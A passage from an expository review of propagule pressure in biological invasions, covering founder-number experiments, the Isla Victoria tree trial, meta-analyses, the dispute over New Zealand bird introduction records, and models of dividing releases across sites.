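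The bird data fit this explanation, since the slope falls to 0.33 if the analysis ignores differences between bird groups and locations. Allowing for location probably doesn't remove the whole problem, because each "location" in these data is an entire country or island with both good and bad sites. Errors in the historical counts would flatten the curve further, since some releases recorded as large were small. Cassey and colleagues also found weaker effects of release size in studies with releases in the thousands, presumably because success is already close to its maximum at about 100 founders.

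The gap between 2.41 and 0.96 may still partly reflect these particular species. Across all 56 of Cassey and colleagues' studies, experiments and historical records showed similar correlations.

The critical range of 10 to 100 founders does not apply to every species. *Onitis alexis* needed about 365 beetles for an even chance of establishing. The National Academies expect success rates to be much lower in the wild than in laboratory containers, mainly because released animals spread out.

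### What the shape implies for prevention

Because the curve levels off, the benefit of reducing the number of individuals arriving depends on the starting number. With $a = 0.05$ and $c = 1$, cutting an inflow from 1,000 individuals to 500, or even to 100, leaves establishment almost certain, while cutting it from 10 to 5 lowers the risk from 39% to 22%. A 90% cut from 50 to 5 lowers the risk from 92% to 22%. An Allee effect increases the proportional benefit of cutting small inflows, so on the S-shaped curve above, going from 10 to 5 lowers the risk from 22% to 6%.

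A large cut in the number of invasive fish that anglers unintentionally carry among their live bait could make establishment much less likely. Drake and Mandrak (2014) simulated this traffic and found that as many as 1,318 lakes could be at high risk. When they cut the number of invasive fish in the bait by 90%, the most common result was no high-risk lakes. Most lakes only rarely received large numbers of these fish, so the cut could leave them with too few founders to have more than a low chance of establishment.

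Cassey and colleagues recommend reducing the number of individuals released to below ten, and ideally to zero, whatever the species or place. That limit would be stricter than necessary for *Onitis alexis*, since even releases of 100 beetles usually fail to establish. But officials rarely know how establishment probability rises with founder number for a species that has not yet arrived, so a strict limit is a reasonable precaution.

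Where they do have an estimate, they can calculate how large a cut they need. Stringham and Lockwood (2021), in *Managing propagule pressure to prevent invasive species establishments*, developed a method that uses the number of individuals in each release, the number of releases and the dose-response curve, which they call the risk-release relationship. If $I$ separate releases of $N$ individuals each follow the same curve, the probability that at least one establishes is

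$$P = 1-e^{-aIN^c}.$$

The method is to reduce $N$ or $I$ one step at a time, recording how much the risk falls, until the risk reaches a chosen target. For example, take six releases of ten individuals on the S-shaped curve, with $a = 0.0025$ and $c = 2$. The total risk is 78%, and the target is 10%. Reducing each release to two individuals lowers the risk to 6%. Reducing only the number of releases cannot reach the target, because even one release of ten has a 22% chance. Four releases of three individuals also meet the target, with a risk of 9%. Officials could choose whichever option costs least.

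The calculation needs all three pieces of information. Stringham and Lockwood found that when one or more was missing, the possible values for the probability of establishment could vary by over 50%. An inspector who knows only that 60 insects arrive each year cannot tell whether they come in one shipment or sixty, which matters greatly if the insects need others nearby to breed.

Klimasmith, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Translating macroecological models to predict microbial establishment probability*, applied the method to a case where people want the newcomer to establish. They added a soil bacterium to pots of grass at four concentrations and checked whether it persisted. On their fitted curve, raising the concentration from about 150 cells per millilitre to 3.3 million increases the chance of establishment from 57% to only 65%. The curve is flat over almost all of this range, so changing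 the dose would do little to help a farmer establish the bacterium or an official keep it out. In their simulations, repeated applications did raise the chance, up to about five applications. That result assumes that each application has the same chance of success, although earlier ones may change the soil's microbial community.

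## Experiments that varied the number of founders

Historical records cannot show on their own that releasing more animals causes success, because the people who released the animals also chose how many to release. Nuñez, Moretti and Simberloff (2011), in *Propagule pressure hypothesis not supported by an 80-year experiment*, point out that land managers and acclimatisation societies may have introduced more individuals of species that had already succeeded elsewhere. Suppose a society releases 200 birds of each species with a good record abroad and 20 of each untried species. If the proven species establish 80% of the time and the untried ones 20% of the time, regardless of how many birds are released, the records will show a strong correlation between numbers and success even though numbers had no effect. Early results can also influence how many animals are released in total. Species that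 fail will have small totals if the society gives up after the first shipment dies, but large totals if it keeps importing more.

In an experiment, the researcher decides how many founders each site receives, so the number cannot depend on how promising a species seemed or how well it did at first. Most experiments also use a single species, which removes differences between species. But experiments are scarce, and they supplied only 11 of the 96 relationships between numbers introduced and establishment in the main analysis by Cassey and colleagues.

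### Insects released in the field

Duncan and colleagues fitted their curves to psyllid releases from a field experiment in New Zealand. Memmott, Craze and colleagues (2005) released *Arytainilla spartiophila*, a psyllid that attacks the weed broom, at 55 sites along a 135 km line. They released groups of 2, 4, 10, 30 and 90 psyllids at ten sites each, and groups of 270 at five sites. Six years later, psyllids were living at 22 of the sites. Larger releases were more likely to establish, but release size mattered only in the first year. That makes sense if colonies are at risk because they are small, since a colony that survives its first year has usually grown.

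Grevstad (1999), in *Experimental Invasions Using Biological Control Introductions*, studied two leaf beetles that eat purple loosestrife, an invasive wetland plant. At 36 sites across central New York State, Grevstad released 20, 60, 180 or 540 beetles and counted them over the next three years. In both species, larger releases established more often.

Populations from larger releases also grew faster. In the simplest model, each beetle's fate is independent of the others, so 20 beetles should multiply about as fast on average as 540. The slower growth in small releases therefore suggests an Allee effect, although Grevstad lists genetic problems as another possibility. In a separate test, Grevstad released 20 egg-carrying females one at a time, and one founded a population that was still there three generations later. One female can therefore be enough, but with only 20 trials, the true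 success rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%.

The same beetles almost never failed when released in larger numbers. Hight, Blossey and colleagues (1995) report in *Establishment of insect biological control agents from Europe against Lythrum salicaria* that both species established at every site where they were released in 1992, regardless of where the beetles came from or how they were released. In cages, more beetles survived from releases of 600 than from releases of 200. If the open releases were of similar size, they were probably large enough that adding more beetles would have made little difference to establishment.

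Finnish researchers tested much smaller groups, moving between 2 and 16 mated females of the water strider *Aquarius najas* into each of 90 streams where the species did not live. Larger groups were more likely to colonise their stream, as were groups drawn from two source populations instead of one. Because the females had mated before the move, a shortage of males cannot explain the early failures among the small groups, though such a shortage could have harmed their offspring.

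Williams (2021) found that both chance and an Allee effect influenced experimental populations in New Zealand of *Neolema ogloblini*, a leaf beetle used there against the weed *Tradescantia*. The beetle experiments in New York also suggested both effects.

### Water fleas, fish and lizards

Some species need very few founders. *Relative importance of colonist quantity, quality, and arrival frequency* (2017) found that introductions of just two water fleas (*Daphnia pulicaria*) did as well as larger or more frequent ones. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because water fleas can reproduce without mating, so two females do not need to find a male. If each female's line independently has only a 10% chance of dying out, both die out just 1% of the time, and adding more founders can barely reduce that risk. The same experiment included a copepod, a small crustacean that does need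 to mate, and its extinction rate depended heavily on the number of separate introductions.

The number of founders has affected establishment in other *Daphnia* populations. In an experiment by Drake, Baggenstos and Lodge, low propagule pressure was associated with failure, and higher propagule pressure often led to success. In *How many founders for a biological invasion?*, Britton and Gozlan (2013) found the same pattern with an invasive fish in replicated ponds.

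Releases with the same number of founders can also differ in how many of those founders are able to produce young. *Propagule size and sex ratio influence colonisation dynamics* describes releases of the brown anole, a lizard, on nine small islands. Where males outnumbered females, the population shrank in the first year, then grew in the second. Release size took longer to have an effect. By the third breeding season, each lizard was producing more offspring on the islands that had received more founders. Nine islands are too few to separate the effects of sex ratio and release size with much confidence, but ten lizards that include eight males are clearly a smaller breeding group than ten that include five.

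### Numbers against site conditions

Experiments can also vary the site and the number of founders together. When Von Holle and Simberloff began their study in the 1990s, the most popular explanation for failed invasions was biotic resistance, in which resident competitors, predators and parasites keep newcomers out. Von Holle told ScienceWatch that they searched the southeastern United States for a site with many native plants and regular disturbance, and chose a stream in southwestern Virginia that floods naturally.

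Von Holle and Simberloff (2005), in *Ecological resistance to biological invasion overwhelmed by propagule pressure*, varied the number of propagules of forest-floor plants and the number of resident species, along a gradient from ground that never flooded to ground that flooded every year. They found that flooding and the number of resident species had a negligible effect compared with the number of propagules. They call it the first experiment to show that propagule pressure matters more than other candidate causes.

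The paper's title slightly overstates the result. The number of propagules and the density of resident plants were the two main constraints on invasion, and density is a feature of the site. Density varied naturally, so something else about the crowded plots could have been responsible, but the experiment does not show that resident plants offer no resistance. Von Holle's summary for ScienceWatch also combines the number of alien species introduced (colonization pressure) with the number of individuals of each (propagule pressure).

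*Long-term propagule pressure overwhelms initial community determination of invader success* reaches a similar conclusion about yellow starthistle, an invader of Californian grassland. Neither the diversity of the resident plants nor digging by pocket gophers significantly affected its success. In *Synergistic Effects of Microenvironmental Heterogeneity and Propagule Pressure* (2025), seed density was the strongest predictor of whether a wetland invader established in an arid region. Dense sowing partly made up for dry ground, and it helped most on the middle and upper slopes, where water was scarce. The year the seeds were collected did not affect initial establishment but did affect later survival.

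In an experiment on fruit flies, *Propagule pressure helps overcome adverse environmental conditions during population establishment* varied the number of founders, the number of introductions and the temperature, and found that temperature had the largest effect. *Prior adaptation, diversity, and introduction frequency* (2018) found that founders' prior adaptation to their new environment was about as important as propagule pressure.

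These rankings depend on the range of conditions each researcher chose. On the average experimental slope, raising the number of founders from 10 to 20 doubles the odds of establishment, while raising it from 10 to 100 multiplies them by 11. Temperature will therefore probably appear to matter more than the number of founders if a researcher compares 10 flies with 20 across a wide range of temperatures, but less if the comparison is between 10 and 100 across a narrow range. Each ranking could be correct for its own experiment, but a general ranking would require ranges that match those of real introductions, and none of these experiments was designed to do that.

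### Short trials under good conditions

Most founder experiments are brief. *Insect population dynamics under Wolbachia-induced cytoplasmic incompatibility* (2024) describes a well-replicated one, designed to measure an Allee effect in the spotted-wing fruit fly. The researchers founded 52 populations with 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 pairs, using more replicates for the smaller sizes, and followed them for nine weeks, or roughly four generations. Inbreeding may take longer than that to cause harm, and rare disasters usually won't occur in so short a time. If a site suffers one every twenty years on average, even a three-year field experiment has an 86% chance of missing it. Short experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about individual bad luck and Allee effects, but little about disasters.

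The fruit flies received fresh food topped with a raspberry each week, and the adults got water and honey three times a week. This care probably helps small groups succeed, as does a cage that keeps them from spreading out.

Researchers also favour species that they can rear and count, such as beetles, flies and water fleas. Animals that breed quickly in captivity tend to outgrow dangerously small populations quickly, so slow breeders such as parrots may need different numbers of founders. Some experiments also remove the early deaths that matter most for establishment. In *Invasive plant richness and abundance synergistically amplify co-invasion success* (2026), researchers planted 12, 24 or 48 invaders in containers of native plants and replaced any that died in the first two weeks. That is reasonable for studying competition, but the experiment therefore cannot test whether more founders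 make establishment more likely.

The choice of site is the most serious limit on what these experiments can show about how much founder numbers matter in general. People who plan an introduction usually pick a place that suits the species. Vercken and colleagues note that planned introductions still often fail, with success rates of up to about 30% in conservation programmes and biological control, and attribute this to the genetics and demography of the founders. In accidental introductions, unsuitable conditions probably cause many of the early extinctions. Experiments at good sites leave out most of those failures, so founder numbers will account for a larger share of the outcomes than they would in accidental introductions.

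### Trees on Isla Victoria

A forestry trial on Isla Victoria, a 3,710-hectare island in Argentina's Nahuel Huapi National Park, avoids several of these limits. From about 1925, foresters planted more than 130 species of foreign trees and shrubs there to see which would grow well. Systematic introductions stopped in the late 1940s, all planting had ended by 1960, and the plantations have been left alone since. The foresters recorded how many of each species they planted, but they chose those numbers themselves, so this was not an experiment with assigned numbers.

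Nuñez and colleagues found records for 18 species, most of them conifers. For each species, they knew how many seedlings the foresters had planted, in how many areas and in how many years. They compared these figures with a 2001 survey in which researchers counted every foreign tree, from seedlings to adults, along strips 10 metres wide. The strips began 100 metres from the plantations and totalled almost 29 km in length.

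None of the three measures was a statistically significant predictor of how many trees had grown up outside the plantations. The number of seedlings planted and the number of years of planting each accounted for 16% of the variation between species, and the number of areas planted accounted for 4%. Scots pine was the most heavily planted species, with about 67,900 seedlings in three areas over 16 years, yet it rarely establishes there. Nuñez and colleagues blame an introduced aphid, which had severely damaged the few wild Scots pines on the island. Only Douglas fir and common juniper had become common outside the plantations, although most of the 18 species have traits, such as small seeds, that would lead botanists to expect them to invade.

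This is a counterexample to the idea that heavy planting guarantees invasion, but it is much weaker evidence that the number planted has no effect. With 18 species, a correlation has to exceed about 0.47 to be statistically significant, and the average effect across Cassey and colleagues' studies corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. A study of this size would therefore fail to detect an effect of average strength more than half the time.

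The 18 species may also be unrepresentative. Eleven had spread outside the plantations, but only about 13 of all 135 species on the island had spread more than 100 metres, which leaves roughly two among the other 117. If, as seems plausible, the foresters kept their best records for the species they planted most, the comparison lacks the lightly planted species that would reveal an effect of numbers.

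The trial also concerns a later stage of invasion than the insect experiments. All 18 species survived in the plantations, where many trees grew large, but they differed in whether their seeds produced new trees at least 100 metres away. Nuñez and colleagues suggest that thousands of trees in a few places may be too few for this spread, and that an invasion may take millions in hundreds of places. In the Southern Hemisphere, the first records of conifer invasions date from around the time large-scale forestry began, even where people had planted smaller numbers as windbreaks or ornaments much earlier. But large plantations also differ from those earlier plantings in other ways, so the timing does not establish a threshold number of trees.

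Eighty years is a short time for trees, so more species could have begun to invade later. A second survey, a decade after the first, found no increase in the proportion of species that had invaded, but those already spreading had become denser and taller.

Seed-eating animals could explain why so much planting produced so little invasion. Moyano, Chiuffo and colleagues (2019), in *The interplay between propagule pressure, seed predation and ectomycorrhizal fungi*, tested this with ponderosa pine, one of the 18 species, on the mainland steppe nearby. They glued seeds to popsicle sticks and set them out in lines at seven distances from a plantation. On half of the lines, seed density imitated natural seed fall, dropping from 100 seeds per square metre at the plantation's edge to 2 at 200 metres, and on the other half it was 20 per square metre at every distance. After 30 days, animals, probably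 mostly native rodents, had eaten about 95% of the seeds outside the plantation. At 200 metres, they ate every seed on the constant-density lines, even though the density there was ten times the natural level.

Moyano and colleagues conclude that propagule pressure overwhelms the seed eaters only at the plantation's edge, where losses were 30 to 40% lower. Their own comparison casts some doubt on that explanation, because losses followed the same pattern on the lines with a constant 20 seeds per square metre. The seeds at the edge therefore seem to have been safer because of their location, not their number. If the animals eat 95% of the seeds however many fall, extra seeds still help, although a pine needs twenty times as many for the same chance of a seedling as it would have without seed eaters. Extra seeds make no difference where the animals eat all of them, as they did at 200 metres.

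A lack of ectomycorrhizal fungi could also stop pines from spreading, because these fungi live on pine roots and pine invasions fail without them. Moyano and colleagues grew pine seedlings for six months in pots of soil from each distance. The fungi colonised about 90% of the root tips in soil from the plantation's edge and about 40% in soil from 200 metres away. Seedlings with fungi were heavier than those without, but neither growth nor survival changed with distance. A lack of fungi therefore probably does not stop the pine from spreading over the first 200 metres at this site, although earlier research on Isla Victoria concluded that a scarcity of fungi can delay the invasion there.

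## What the meta-analyses found and how the bird data were disputed

Studies of founder numbers have had mixed results. Psyllids in New Zealand established more often from larger releases, but on Isla Victoria the number of trees planted did not predict which species spread. A meta-analysis converts many such results to a common scale and averages them. The largest one on propagule pressure, by Cassey and colleagues, found a clear positive effect. But much of the evidence comes from old records of bird releases, and for about a decade the ecologist Michael Moulton and several co-authors argued that other biologists had misread those records.

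### The average effect in 56 studies

Cassey and colleagues' searches turned up about 3,000 papers. Three-quarters were irrelevant, such as medical papers or reviews without any analysis. The team read the other 769 closely and rejected 713, most of them because they inferred founder numbers from genetics or dealt with spread instead of establishment. The remaining 56 studies, published between 1986 and 2016, reported 96 relationships between propagule pressure and establishment. Several studies reused the same records, and eight of them analysed New Zealand's bird introductions. The team sorted the relationships into 43 groups so that repeated analyses of the same records would not be counted as independent evidence.

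They converted each result to a correlation coefficient $r$, which runs from −1 to 1, and then to a quantity called Fisher's $Z_r$:

$$Z_r = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

$Z_r$ is easier to average than $r$ because its precision depends almost entirely on the sample size, whereas the precision of $r$ also depends on how strong the correlation is. The mean $Z_r$ was 0.47 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.59), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 (0.33 to 0.53). Squaring the correlation gives 0.19, so propagule pressure accounts for about a fifth of the variance in success. If half of all releases were large and half of all releases succeeded, a correlation of 0.44 would mean that 72% of the large releases succeeded and 28% of the small ones did.

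An average like this can be too high if researchers publish striking results but not weak ones. Published small studies then tend to have larger effects than big ones. Cassey and colleagues tested for this pattern and did not find it.

The individual results varied far more than sampling error could explain. The standard deviation of the effect was 0.20 between groups of studies and 0.41 between relationships within the same group. If the true effects are normally distributed with that much spread, about 15% of them are negative. Cassey and colleagues call the effect "remarkably consistent". The mean was positive in every subset of the data they examined, so the phrase is fair for the averages, but it describes the individual results poorly.

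### What changed the effect and what did not

The effect was larger in analyses that used propagule pressure as the only predictor (62 of the 96 relationships) than in analyses that included other predictors. One likely reason is that the number released is partly a proxy for other factors. For example, if fast-breeding birds are cheaper to buy, people will release more of them, and an analysis that omits breeding rate will attribute some of its effect to the number released. Another reason is purely statistical, since correlated predictors share the variation they explain, and adding one to an analysis tends to shrink the estimates for the others.

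Effects were smaller for plants than for animals, though only ten relationships concerned plants. The difference may be because many plants can reproduce without a partner. Among studies that had counts of individuals, those that sorted releases into a few size categories found stronger effects than those that used the counts directly. Cassey and colleagues warn against such categories, because researchers who choose the cut-offs after seeing the data will exaggerate the effect.

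These factors explain little of the variation. The number of predictors was the most influential factor in the full data set, but accounting for it reduced the standard deviation between groups of studies only from 0.20 to 0.18.

The results did not differ detectably with the scale of the study, from field plots to the whole world, or with whether researchers ran an experiment, used historical counts or relied on a proxy, such as the number of nineteenth-century catalogues that sold a plant. But the analysis included only 11 experimental relationships and five local ones, so it could have missed fairly large differences. Proxies would be expected to give weaker results because they add error. Later studies using proxies have also found positive results. For example, *Propagule pressure from historic U.S. plant sales explains establishment but not invasion* (Fertakos and Bradley 2024) used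 old sales of ornamental plants.

Critics had suspected that New Zealand's birds were responsible for the whole pattern. The average effect in studies of those birds was large, at 0.74 (0.48 to 0.99), which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.63 and about 40% of the variance. Cassey and colleagues conclude that New Zealand is not notably different, because this interval overlaps the one for all studies. That test is weak because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. The lower limit for New Zealand is also just above the overall mean, so the effect may well be stronger there. However, only eight of the 56 studies used New Zealand bird records, and removing them would lower the mean only to about 0.43 if every study had equal weight.

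### Consistency and rank

Cassey and colleagues averaged the effect of only one predictor, the number released. Their mean of 0.47 is much better evidence that this effect is widespread than that it is the largest. It cannot show that the number released matters more than climate or breeding rate, because they did not estimate those effects from the same studies.

*Lessons from the establishment of exotic species* (2005), an earlier meta-analysis that Cassey also led, did compare kinds of predictor, though only for birds. It found that event-level variables, such as the number released, predicted establishment most consistently. The most consistent predictor may not explain the most failures, however. A predictor that determines the outcome in some places and is irrelevant in others could explain more failures than one that has a moderate effect everywhere.

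In other groups of organisms, the number of individuals introduced stands out less from other predictors. In 49 studies available by 2008, biologists had tested 115 characteristics of birds, fish, insects, mammals, plants, shellfish, and reptiles and amphibians. Only three characteristics were associated with establishment in at least four independent data sets and had no contrary results. These were the number of individuals that arrived or were released, a good match between the species and the local climate or habitat, and a history of successful invasion elsewhere.

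Theory also does not imply that the number of individuals released matters more than species traits. *The role of species traits*, a meta-analysis of birds, points out that the usual reasons for expecting large releases to do better also imply that traits should matter. If chance deaths and Allee effects threaten small populations, a species that multiplies quickly or finds mates easily should escape the danger sooner.

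### The dispute over 832 bird introductions

Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, examined 832 introductions with a known number of birds, from a worldwide database that Sol and colleagues published in 2012. They argued that the data did not support propagule pressure as the main determinant of success. Their counts, grouped into four size ranges, are as follows.

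| Birds released | Introductions | Established | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 227 | 64 | 28% |
| 11–100 | 308 | 105 | 34% |
| 101–1,000 | 202 | 104 | 51% |
| More than 1,000 | 95 | 38 | 40% |

Moulton and Cropper concentrated on the first two rows. The difference between 28% and 34% is not statistically significant, and they found no trend within the first row. Of 67 introductions of two birds, 18 succeeded (27%), as did 4 of 17 introductions of ten (24%). They reasoned that the number released should matter most when it is very small, so the lack of a trend there is strong evidence against the hypothesis.

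Blackburn and co-authors replied in 2020 with *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*. They objected that the range from 2 to 10 birds is too narrow and leaves out 73% of the data. When they widened it to 2 to 49 birds, establishment success rose significantly with the number released. The lower rows of the table support them, because the gap between 28% for the smallest introductions and 48% for all those of more than 100 birds is far too large to be due to chance.

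It is still odd that the success rate stayed flat across the smallest introductions. If every bird had the same independent chance of founding a population, and releases of six birds succeeded 28% of the time, releases of two should succeed about 10% of the time and releases of ten about 42%. Differences between places and unrecorded failures of small releases could each flatten that rise.

Moulton and Cropper also divided all 832 introductions into 38 size classes and looked for a trend in the success rates. They estimated a log-odds slope of 0.11, with a standard error of 0.21, and reported no significant relationship. But one class contained 227 introductions and another only four, so some rates are much more reliable than others. For the class with 227 introductions, their chart showed an interval from below 0% to almost 100%. That class had 64 successes, and a correct interval runs from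 23% to 34%.

When Blackburn and co-authors weighted each class properly, the slope was 0.23 with a standard error of 0.06, almost four standard errors above zero. The two results are consistent, because an estimate of 0.11 with a standard error of 0.21 is compatible with a true slope of 0.23. It is also compatible with a slope of zero, so it provides little evidence about whether the effect exists.

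Moulton and Cropper had themselves found a significant positive slope when they analysed the introductions one by one, but they did not trust it. Five species of game bird account for 280 of the 832 introductions, and repeated introductions of pheasants are not independent tests of a general rule. The analysis also combined very different birds and places.

The 2020 re-analysis dealt with this concern by allowing success rates to differ between bird orders, families and locations. This raised the slope from 0.33 to 0.96, whereas similar adjustments usually reduced the effect of numbers in the studies that Cassey and colleagues pooled. The slope rose because people released game birds in large numbers, but these birds tend to establish less often than others from a release of the same size. Game birds make up about half of the data and pull down the success rate of large introductions, which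 probably also explains the dip above 1,000 birds. The slope was 0.58 within game birds alone and, after allowing for family and location, 1.21 among all the other birds.

This model only partly addresses the objection about repetition, because it distinguishes families but not species. Many introductions of one pheasant species therefore still count for too much. But the slope of 0.96 is more than eight standard errors above zero, so the effect would be doubtful only if the true standard error were about four times the estimated one.

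### Whether success led to more releases

If people released more birds of a species because it was already succeeding, better statistics cannot show that large releases helped it establish. *A reassessment of the role of propagule pressure* (Moulton, Cropper and Avery 2011) makes this argument about the songbirds and their relatives introduced to New Zealand. Settlers there badly wanted birds that ate insects. One train had to stop because crushed caterpillars had made the rails too slippery. If a species seemed to be thriving and useful in one district, people elsewhere had good reason to order more, and some orders may have gone out before anyone knew that the first birds had survived. Counting all these birds would make it look as if the successful species had needed hundreds of founders.

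To remove the surplus, Moulton and colleagues used the numbers released in each of four districts. For a species that succeeded, they took the smallest number that had been enough in any district, and for one that failed, the largest number that had not been enough. House sparrows, for example, counted as 14, the number released in Otago, instead of the 307 released across all four districts. The brambling, a finch, counted as 117, the number that failed in Canterbury.

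The result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Across the 28 species with the best evidence of release, the median total released was about 600 birds for species that succeeded and about 47 for those that failed. On Moulton and colleagues' measure, the medians are 34 and 33, and they found no significant difference. Using a longer list of 41 species lowers the median for failures to 8, but the difference was still not significant when they combined the two main islands. That list includes species that people may have brought to New Zealand without releasing them.

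This measure overcorrects. Taking the lowest number for one group and the highest for the other makes the groups look more alike, even if typical releases were much larger in the first. It also assumes that each district's birds became established without help from birds released elsewhere. For example, it counts two redpolls in Wellington as a sufficient release, but 209 were released in Auckland, on the same island, and Wellington's later redpolls could easily have descended from those.

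Moulton and colleagues made a stronger case when they questioned the records. Two influential studies of the same introductions gave different totals for 26 of 42 species. One source of confusion was the Wanganui society's offer to pay for 100 pairs of house sparrows. Its former secretary, Walter Buller, wrote in 1888 that the offer had succeeded, and a later researcher recorded 200 birds. But in 1868 Buller had written that the offer brought only four sparrows, which had nested. Inflating the total for a successful species in this way would exaggerate the effect of the number of birds released.

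Blackburn, Prowse and colleagues defended the usual interpretation in *Passerine introductions to New Zealand support a positive effect of propagule pressure* (2011). In *Propagule pressure as a driver of establishment success* (2013), the same team directly tested the alternative, that success had led to more releases. They derived six predictions from it, and the New Zealand data contradicted all six. Success did not consistently affect later introductions. The number released also predicted establishment among birds that people had released only once. This result is the most persuasive, because a single release cannot be a response to its own success.

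Moulton, Cropper and Avery (2013) took another approach in *Is propagule size the critical factor in predicting introduction outcomes*, comparing successful and failed releases of the same species. They used 11 species that had established in some parts of New Zealand, Australia and North America but failed in others. A computer randomly drew one successful and one failed release of each species, compared the two sets, and repeated this 100,000 times. They found no support for an effect of the number of birds released, even when they added together the releases within a region.

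Comparing a species with itself is a sensible way to remove differences between species, but 11 species is a small sample, and the records rarely show which release founded a population. Moulton and colleagues therefore counted every release in a region as a success if the species eventually established there. Otago's first two blackbirds count as a success even though the society later released dozens more. If the first pair died and a later, larger group founded the population, this scoring counts a failed small release as a success and so hides the effect of release size that the test was meant to detect.

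In *New records for passerine introductions to the Otago Acclimatisation Region*, Moulton, Santos and colleagues (2014) found 26 releases in the Otago society's annual reports that are missing from Thomson's 1922 book, the standard history of New Zealand's introductions. For example, Thomson listed 169 starlings for Otago, and the reports added another 746. Between 1876 and 1882 the society had released 1,779 birds of ten species that it had already introduced. Moulton and colleagues saw these repeat releases as evidence for what biologists called the "Franklin Delano Roosevelt effect", after the president's advice to try something and, "If it works, keep doing it."

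Pipek, Pyšek and Blackburn (2015), in *A clarification of the origins of birds released*, checked the origins of these birds in newspapers and the society's letters and cashbooks. At least 807 had come from Otago, where trappers caught them for release elsewhere. All 154 starlings released in 1876 were local birds. The society sent 773 of the birds to other regions or abroad, and at most 425 could have been new arrivals in Otago. Starlings can be trapped by the hundred only where they are already common, so most of these birds came from an established population and could not have contributed to its establishment.

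The Otago reports show that people released more birds of species that had already succeeded. But Thomson generally left out birds moved within the country, so these releases did not inflate the totals in most earlier analyses. Pipek and colleagues also found the opposite effect in one case, where shipments of yellowhammers to Auckland stopped in 1871 because the species had established there. If people often stopped after a success, the totals for successful species would be lower, and the effect of the number released would look weaker than it is.

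Thomson's figures still contain errors. For example, he missed a large shipment of birds in 1875. Pipek et al. reconstructed the history of the yellowhammer's introduction, including the ships used and the survival rates on board, and found that some imported birds died before release or went on to Australia. Similar work on other species would improve the disputed data. For now, experiments provide the strongest evidence against reverse causation.

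### How much the number released explains

The effect in the bird data is real but modest. In the 2020 re-analysis, the number of birds released accounted for 12.5% of the variation in establishment, measured on the model's own scale (marginal pseudo-$R^2$). Number released, order, family and location together accounted for 48%.

This comparison of causes is unfair because the number released is a single measurement, whereas a label such as "New Zealand" covers everything that birds there had in common, including the climate, the predators and the care they received on the voyage. But the figures do rule out the idea that most introductions fail simply because people released too few birds. Moulton and Cropper attribute that idea to their opponents, who reject it and regard unsuitable places as a major cause of failure. Both sides can accept the case of the chukar, a partridge that did not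 establish in Minnesota even after people released 85,000.

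## One large release or many small ones

If many introductions fail because the place is unsuitable, as the chukars' apparently did in Minnesota, someone with a fixed number of animals might do better to spread them over several places or years. But smaller groups are more vulnerable to Allee effects and to chance deaths and failures to breed. The best division depends on which of these causes of failure is most likely.

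### Dividing 100 founders

Suppose a biologist has 100 insects to release, each with a 2% chance of founding a lasting line. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%. Splitting them among ten meadows instead of releasing them all in one doesn't change this result, because the calculation still multiplies the same 100 probabilities of failure.

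Now suppose that each site has a 50% chance of a disaster that kills every insect there. A single release of 100 succeeds 43% of the time. If the biologist makes ten releases of 10 at separate sites, each has about a 9% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 62%.

Finally, suppose there are no disasters, but groups of fewer than 20 always die out, which is a crude version of a strong Allee effect. Ten releases of 10 then have no chance of establishing, while a single release of 100 still has an 87% chance.

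| Division | Independent founders | 50% risk of disaster at each site | Groups below 20 always fail | Both dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 release of 100 | 87% | 43% | 87% | 43% |
| 2 releases of 50 | 87% | 53% | 87% | 53% |
| 5 releases of 20 | 87% | 60% | 87% | 60% |
| 10 releases of 10 | 87% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 releases of 1 | 87% | 63% | 0% | 0% |

With both dangers, the best choice is five releases of 20, the smallest groups that can survive. Making fewer, larger releases to be more cautious would give up little, since even two releases provide half of the possible gain from spreading the risk. The gain also depends on disasters striking each site independently. If one drought killed the insects at all ten sites, ten releases would do no better than one.

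Real Allee effects are usually more gradual than this cut-off. If $T$ founders are divided equally among $I$ separate sites, the earlier equation for several releases on the S-shaped curve becomes

$$P = 1-e^{-aT^cI^{1-c}}.$$

When $c = 1$, $I$ disappears from the equation, so only the total number of founders matters. When $c$ is greater than 1, splitting the same total into more releases lowers the chance of success. With $a = 0.0025$ and $c = 2$, 20 founders have a 63% chance if released together but only a 10% chance if released as ten separate pairs.

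### Models of repeated releases

Haccou and Iwasa (1996), in *Establishment probability in fluctuating environments*, used a branching process to study the benefit of spreading risk. In this type of model, each individual in every generation leaves a random number of offspring. According to *Parsing propagule pressure*, they found that several small introductions are more likely to succeed in the long run than a single large one, and that a more variable environment lowers the chance of success however the founders are divided.

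Spreading founders across independent conditions can make it less likely that they all fail. Let $q$ be the probability that one founder's line dies out, which is higher in bad conditions than in good ones. If $N$ founders share the same conditions, they all fail with probability $E[q^N]$, where $E$ means the average over possible conditions. If each founder meets its own independent conditions, they all fail with probability $(E[q])^N$, which is never larger than $E[q^N]$. In the disaster example, $q$ is either 1 or 0.98, so the probability that all founders fail is 57% if they share conditions and 37% if their conditions are independent.

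This argument assumes that founders don't help one another. Drolet and Locke (2016), in *Relative importance of propagule size and propagule number*, simulated introductions with and without Allee effects. Many small introductions did better without Allee effects, but a few large ones did better with them.

Even without an explicit Allee effect, spreading releases over time has a disadvantage, because animals held back cannot breed in the meantime. Cassey, Prowse and Blackburn (2014) simulated bird introductions in *A population model for predicting the successful establishment of introduced bird species* and found that a single large release always did best, even when conditions varied greatly from year to year. *Parsing propagule pressure* notes that the simulated birds multiplied slowly. Spreading releases over time is therefore less certain to help than spreading them over independent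 sites.

In *Decomposing propagule pressure*, Wittmann, Metzler and colleagues (2014) instead considered species that people repeatedly introduce by accident. Their model holds the average number of individuals arriving per year constant and varies whether they come in small, frequent groups or large, rare ones. Groups arrive at random times in the same area, so later arrivals can join survivors of earlier introductions.

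Larger groups make the yearly total more variable. If groups of size $s$ arrive at an average rate $f$, the number of individuals arriving over a time $t$ has mean $sft$ and variance $s^2ft$. Suppose an average of ten animals arrive each year. If they come singly, the chance of 30 or more in one year is about 1 in 4 million. If they come in groups of ten, it is 8%. A population that needs about 30 animals to start growing is therefore much more likely to establish if they arrive in groups of ten.

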